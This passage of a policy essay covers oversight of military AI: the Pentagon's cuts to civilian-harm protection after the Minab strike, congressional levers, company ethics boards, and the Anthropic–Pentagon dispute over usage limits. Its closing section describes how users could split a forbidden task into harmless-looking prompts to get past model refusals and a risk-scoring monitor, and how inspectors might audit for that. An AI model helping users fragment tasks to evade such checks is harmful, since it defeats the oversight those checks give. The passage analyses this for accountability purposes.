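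A steering committee of senior officials was supposed to run the programme. It met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024, and had not met again by September 2025. It hadn't worked well before then either. It didn't assign offices to the actions until the last month in which it met, and some assignments were as vague as "combatant commands". The tool for tracking progress relied on self-reported data, which an official admitted was incomplete and inaccurate.

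Officials refused to let the inspectors use that tool or watch a committee meeting, even though the inspectors work inside the Pentagon and were asking about a mostly unclassified management plan. This is a bad sign for any inquiry into AI, because officials may well refuse access to a model too.

The Army stopped paying for a database that would have stored reports of civilian harm in one format. The inspector general said it was on track for first use in October 2025, but also reported that testers had found it unusable, so it might have been late anyway. The Center needed the database for three of the nine purposes Congress had given the Center. The database could have helped the military corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. On 14 May 2026, the day after the review's date, the commander of US forces in the Middle East said the military had no means of doing so, according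 to The Intercept (2026).

The Center lost many of its staff and leaders. The inspector general gave no number, but the Center shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report cited in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). In July, two defence officials confirmed that it still had nine staff and said they were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab. The Center has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm. This might help a small staff review more files if someone has time to check the results.

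The review can't show that the cuts led to the Minab strike, because the inspectors finished their work five months before the war and did not examine AI. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports that current and former officials said the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the previous year. They may be right, since a red team looking for reasons to doubt a target could have found the school's website. But some of these officials had built the programme, and nobody had measured its effect. In 2024 GAO advised the Pentagon to set goals and measures for assessing that effect, but the Pentagon, then under President Biden, rejected the advice.

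### The Pentagon's reply

U.S. law requires a senior civilian official to oversee the Pentagon's policy on civilian casualties, and lists what the policy must cover. A separate law requires the Pentagon to run the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In February 2025 officials proposed closing or shrinking the Center, and that May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring it. By April 2026 Congress had not repealed the law, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision on the Center. Parts of the military stopped work on civilian protection anyway, and one command had largely given up its specialist staff and duties by March 2025.

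The inspector general sent the Pentagon a draft of the review in September 2025, recommending a plan to ensure that the Pentagon complied with both laws. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied on 11 December, 11 weeks before the Minab strike. He saw no need for a plan, arguing that the Pentagon was already complying because it had named the senior official and the Center still had full-time staff. The Joint Staff also said the military was meeting its legal duties, and disputed several criticisms of the steering committee.

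The inspector general replied that naming an official was not enough because the law also requires that official to oversee compliance and the Center to perform specific tasks. This is the better reading, since otherwise the Pentagon could satisfy the law with one employee and an otherwise unstaffed Center. The review concluded only that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy, while Just Security concluded that the Pentagon was violating federal law.

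President Trump had dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025, and Just Security notes concerns about the successor's political independence. The review's critical findings suggest that the inspector general's staff could still do honest work, but Wes Bryant, the Center's former head of harm assessments, called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Bryant lost his job in the cuts, but his complaint has some basis because the review left out the cut from 40 staff to nine.

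The Pentagon has shown only faint signs of restoring the civilian-protection programme. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported in August that criticism might lead the Pentagon to bring back part of it. Central Command held a symposium on preventing civilian harm in October, and Colby's office expects to finish reviewing the wider policy by the end of December. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced new money or staff for the Center.

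### What Congress did about it

Two days after the review's date, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll at a hearing, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." Driscoll acknowledged the legal duty and attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation, according to Military Times. Two months later, the Center still had nine people.

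Congress had changed the Pentagon's behaviour earlier, though slowly. It passed the law on civilian-casualty policy in 2018, and the Pentagon named the senior official that October but did not issue the policy until December 2023. The law on the Center has probably also prevented its closure, because officials thought Congress would have to repeal the law first. Bryant told Turse that they kept "a thread of the program" mostly so they could claim to be following the law. But the law sets no minimum staff and no penalty, so officials could ignore most of its purpose.

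Letters from members of Congress have achieved less. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. On 13 July, in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), a group of senators demanded the complete, unredacted investigation and a plan to prevent a repeat. The Pentagon has not publicly answered either request in substance. The signatories were mostly or entirely from the minority party, which cannot issue subpoenas on its own.

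Democrats won both chambers in November, and Smith is in line to chair the House committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A chair can call witnesses and, with the committee's support, issue a subpoena for the investigation and Maven's logs. The administration could still fight the subpoena in court, which might take years.

Congress may get faster results by withholding money. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 held back a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon gave legislators unedited video of its strikes on boats in Latin American waters. While Congress was considering the bill, Hegseth agreed to show members of the armed services committees the video of one disputed strike. Legislators could set similar conditions now. The Pentagon wants $67 billion for operations against Iran, which would traditionally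 need some Democratic votes in the Senate, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### AI in the defence acts for 2026 and 2027

Each year Congress passes a defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the armed forces and is the main route for new rules on military AI. The fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models. The team has until June 2027 to produce a common method of assessment. The act also creates a steering committee on more advanced AI and requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons.

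The notice of waivers is the most useful of these for oversight, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it because a statute requires it. But the notice would not cover the hypothetical targeting tool, which probably falls outside the directive. The new assessment team could examine such a tool, but the team is part of the Pentagon, which has struggled to staff its existing responsible-AI office.

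The fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act is not yet final. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by October the full House had passed its bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. In November negotiators were still combining the two bills, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Senator Tim Kaine expected negotiators to settle the act at the same time as defence spending, which the parties were also disputing.

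Both bills try to make the Pentagon release the Minab report. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon 30 days to submit the report after completing it. But the Pentagon says the investigation is still continuing, and it could avoid the deadline by never declaring the investigation finished. A fixed date would work better, with an interim report if the work was incomplete.

The Senate's proposal that weapons record how they select targets would help future investigators, but it might not cover a tool like Maven, which officers use before anyone fires a weapon. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA has suggested the simpler step of requiring the Pentagon's yearly report to Congress on civilian casualties to state whether AI was involved in each incident. Current law requires the report but not that detail. A yes-or-no answer would reveal little by itself, since nearly every strike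 may soon involve some AI, but the Pentagon would at least have to check each incident.

### The House of Lords and the British government

British legislators examined AI weapons before any comparable disaster. A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 on the subject and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December. The committee concluded that the government had not kept its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" in practice. It wanted human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life, procurement procedures suited to AI, and enough information and debating time for Parliament to scrutinise policy before problems arose.

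In its February 2024 reply, the government refused to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, which the committee considered necessary for sensible policy. The refusal makes scrutiny harder because a minister can say that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but legislators have no agreed definition to check a particular drone against. The committee also wanted Britain to lead efforts to ban AI from nuclear command and control. The government repeated its pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human political control, which leaves room for AI in systems that advise the people in charge.

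The clearest change after the inquiry was the release of the defence ethics panel's minutes, though others had also pressed the government for this. The committee could not force ministers to do anything else, but they had to publicly explain each refusal, so the inquiry met more of Bovens's test of accountability than the ethics panel does. However, the inquiry dealt with policy, and the committee did not inspect a live targeting system or the records of a strike.

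### Reports to Congress drafted by AI

Congress depends heavily on reports that the Pentagon writes about itself, and the Pentagon has begun to draft some of them with AI. Rogelberg reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described loading the relevant papers into a model and getting a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Another official said a short-staffed team had used the department's AI service to produce its best report in five years, but did not identify the report.

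Congress required 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. If each took 200 hours, the 2020 reports would occupy about 140 people full time, and many probably get little attention. A quick first draft by AI could leave experts more time to check the facts, but it could also let an official sign a report that nobody has read closely. Neither official offered evidence about accuracy.

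A wrong description can pass from one report to the next, as happened with the NSA's description of its alert list. An AI model that drafts this year's report from last year's would tend to repeat such a mistake. It would also leave out anything nobody had given it, such as an analyst's note in a separate system.

Neither official mentioned reports on civilian casualties. If the Pentagon does use AI to draft them, Congress could require a named official to certify the figures and keep the source documents for inspectors. The model's draft would then matter less, because investigators could compare the finished report with the evidence and would know whom to question about any difference.

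## Company ethics boards and contract limits on military use

Investigators and legislators usually examine a military AI system after something has gone wrong. The company that built it can act earlier, by refusing to sell it or by limiting its use in the contract. Some technology companies have set up ethics boards to advise them on these decisions. Suppliers are an odd check on military use because they are unelected and earn money from the sale, but they know a good deal about how their models fail, and a defence minister cannot dismiss their staff.

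### Designing a company ethics board

A company that wants an ethics board has five main choices to make, and each has a weaker and a stronger version:

| Choice | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Answers the questions managers choose to ask | Reviews products before release |
| Legal form | A committee of employees that managers can close | A separate body with rights under a contract or through shares |
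| Members | The company appoints and removes them | Members choose their successors and lose their seats only for misconduct |
| Voting | Meets when the company calls it, and only advises | Can call urgent meetings and make binding decisions |
| Resources | Depends on the company for each year's money and for all its information | Has money set aside for several years, and can question staff and hire experts |

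An ethics board's legal form matters most when the board and the company disagree. A company that breaks a contractual promise to obey an outside board would typically have to pay compensation, but could still go ahead with the work the board rejected. Shares give a firmer right. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, created a special class of shares for a group of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who can use them to elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees have no direct vote on a military contract, but they can choose directors who would refuse one.

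Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about which posts stay on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta funds it several years in advance through a trust. Few companies would let such a board make binding decisions about whether to sell a major product.

Outside board members are more independent than employees, but they often see only what managers send them. On military work, they may also lack the security clearance to learn what the customer does with the product. Employees can ask a colleague what is really going on, but the company can easily remove them. In 2022 Twitter dismissed so many of its ethical AI staff that the team effectively ceased to exist.

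### Google's council and its weapons pledge

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone video. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The principles still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity.

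In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to advise it on hard questions under its AI principles. Employees objected to Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, was also controversial, and another member publicly resigned. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

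Drukarch and Viktorova, in *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, conclude that an AI ethics council needs an open process for choosing members and real authority, with project approvals and budgets depending on its reviews. An open process might have saved Google's council, but if the council had lacked that authority, Google could still have signed any contract it wanted.

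The employees had more effect than the council. Their protest got Google out of Maven and may also have delayed the product, but the Pentagon continued with other companies, and Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, which had lasted less than seven years and which it could end without anyone's permission. Two Google executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

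### Axon's armed drones

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The board held two official meetings a year. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. A university centre on policing supplied research and drafted reports.

In 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for that purpose. Both published their positions, so the board's influence is easier to verify than that of the British defence panel.

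In 2022 Axon asked its ethics board about a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. The board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Axon had not consulted the board, and nine members, most of the board, resigned.

Axon paused the project as the resignations became public. The members probably contributed to the pause, but the plan had also drawn fierce criticism from outside, and the board's earlier vote had not stopped the announcement. Axon later replaced the board with a new advisory council. The 2019 decision held for about six years, until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people.

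Resigning gave the members publicity, but they could do it only once, and afterwards they had no inside view of what Axon was building. Board members at a company doing classified work would have even less leverage, since they could go to prison for explaining why they had resigned.

### What "any lawful use" means

A supplier can also write limits into its terms of sale. Usage policies, which are common for commercial AI, list things that customers may not do with the product. The supplier can forbid uses that are legal.

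The Pentagon decided in January 2026 to stop accepting contract limits on military use. In his AI strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. The department also told staff to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* warned contractors that the requirement conflicts with common safety terms and that willingness to accept it could help decide who wins contracts.

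The two kinds of term treat surveillance differently. American agencies can buy some commercial data about people, such as records of where their phones have been, without a warrant. Analysts could never read all of it, but a model could combine it into profiles of millions of people. A usage policy against mass surveillance would forbid such profiling, while a contract for any lawful use would allow it unless Congress or a court had made it illegal.

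The law has a similar gap on weapons. No American law bans autonomous weapons in general, and the Pentagon can change its own directive on them. Under the clause, government lawyers also make the first judgment about what is lawful, and officials can get this wrong in good faith, as NSA officials did with the agency's alert list.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed many uses that the commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited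 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a danger. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's chatbot website. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon's testers could check the first argument, but the second is a political judgement about what the law ought to forbid.

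Both limits would probably have allowed the hypothetical targeting tool, because a commander approves each strike. Claude reportedly suggested targets in Iran through Maven, so the Pentagon seems to have read the policy the same way. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has described much wider restrictions. In an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. His description is hard to reconcile with the court's account, unless he meant the terms for ordinary customers.

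On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or force it to provide Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Together, the two threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei refused to accept Hegseth's terms.

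On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even unrelated ones. The formal designation came four days later, supported by a four-page memo from Michael. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

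### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law against sabotage by an adversary (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
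| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might restrict what Claude could do |
| Effect | Bars the order to all agencies and the wider boycott | The Pentagon can remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on the government's concessions. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government dropped that claim after the company gave unrebutted evidence that it had no access to models in use. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon did not trust the company, and Lin found that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's statements to the press.

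The appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The court considered future versions of the model and found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

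Any supplier that trains its own models could build in refusals, so the majority's fear applies to all of them to some degree. The fear is reasonably greater for a company that has announced uses it will not allow. But the Pentagon knew about those limits and tests each version before using it, so the danger is much smaller than that of a hidden flaw.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The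 court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December. In November Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood at the time, so a later change in policy could not loosen them. It also said it would run its own safety software, with cleared staff involved. After criticism, it added clearer language against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

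If the contract works as OpenAI described, it is stricter than a bare "any lawful use" clause. But the directive it relies on permits autonomous weapons that pass a senior review, so OpenAI's limit on weapons is looser than Anthropic's. Amodei, whose company had just lost the business to OpenAI, called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted in Lin's order.

Elon Musk's xAI accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work. Google, which had left Project Maven eight years earlier, reportedly accepted it in April 2026. The reported terms include a statement that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but they give the company no right to veto lawful operations.

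One supplier's refusal has little effect on what the military can do if others offer something nearly as good. A company has more influence when its product is clearly better. Even after the designation, government agencies were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding flaws in software, and the press reported that the NSA had begun using it.

### Should a company have a say?

The Pentagon's argument starts from democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Hegseth therefore accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. On practical grounds, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Michael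 said Anthropic had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could phone it in real time to ask for an exception, but a commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's answer. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

People who like Anthropic's limits on military use may not like how other owners use the same power. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Ukrainians had no vote on that decision, whether or not it was wise.

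Companies are normally free to turn down work. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The disagreement is about whether a company may set conditions on a sale, and whether the government may respond with anything harsher than buying elsewhere.

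Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that punishing Anthropic could discourage safety work across the industry, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They wrote that no company can keep its promises on safety if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. The signatories served under both parties, though the best known, such as Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, worked for President Biden. Anthropic similarly warned the court that American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

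A supplier's refusal matters more when public oversight is weak. The case for leaving decisions about military use to elected governments is strongest when legislators, courts and watchdogs can see what those governments decide. But PCLOB has no quorum, the Pentagon has not released its findings on the Minab school, and NSPM-11 names nobody outside the chain of command to check compliance. A public quarrel with a supplier may therefore be one of the few ways people learn what the military wants to be able to do. The public learned from the dispute that the Pentagon had refused to agree in a contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans.

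That makes refusal useful, but a company still isn't a good overseer. In Bovens's terms, Anthropic could impose a consequence by withholding its product, but the Pentagon had no duty to explain its conduct to the company. A company can also abandon its limits when its managers or the market change, as Google did. Congress could do better by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, and voters could remove the legislators who wrote them.

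### What a supplier can check on a classified network

A supplier that wins a contractual limit still has to find out whether the customer obeys it, and Anthropic could not do this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". The company cannot see what Pentagon staff type into Claude, and it cannot change or switch off a model they are using. This is why Amodei did not know how the military had used Claude in Iran. He would probably learn of a breach only from a contractor, a leak or the news.

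Even asking about military use can be risky for a supplier, which may discourage others from asking. Michael told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and he gave this as one reason to distrust the company. The record does not show what the executive was worried about, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

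A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which doesn't depend on anyone monitoring its use. But a model on a closed network may be unable to tell whether a person really approved a target. Users can also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, for example by asking the model to rank buildings and then passing the list to a separate program that launches drones. Such training also makes disputes with the customer more likely, since the appeals court counted the restrictions built into Claude as support for the designation.

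The government already holds the most promising evidence of whether users follow the contract limits, because Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score and records it. The monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot read the scores, but an inspector general with clearance presumably could. The inspector could count the high scores, read a sample of those prompts, and tell Congress and the supplier each year whether anyone had broken the limits, without describing any operation. To catch tasks split into low-scoring prompts, the inspector would also have to read some of those prompts and trace where the answers went.
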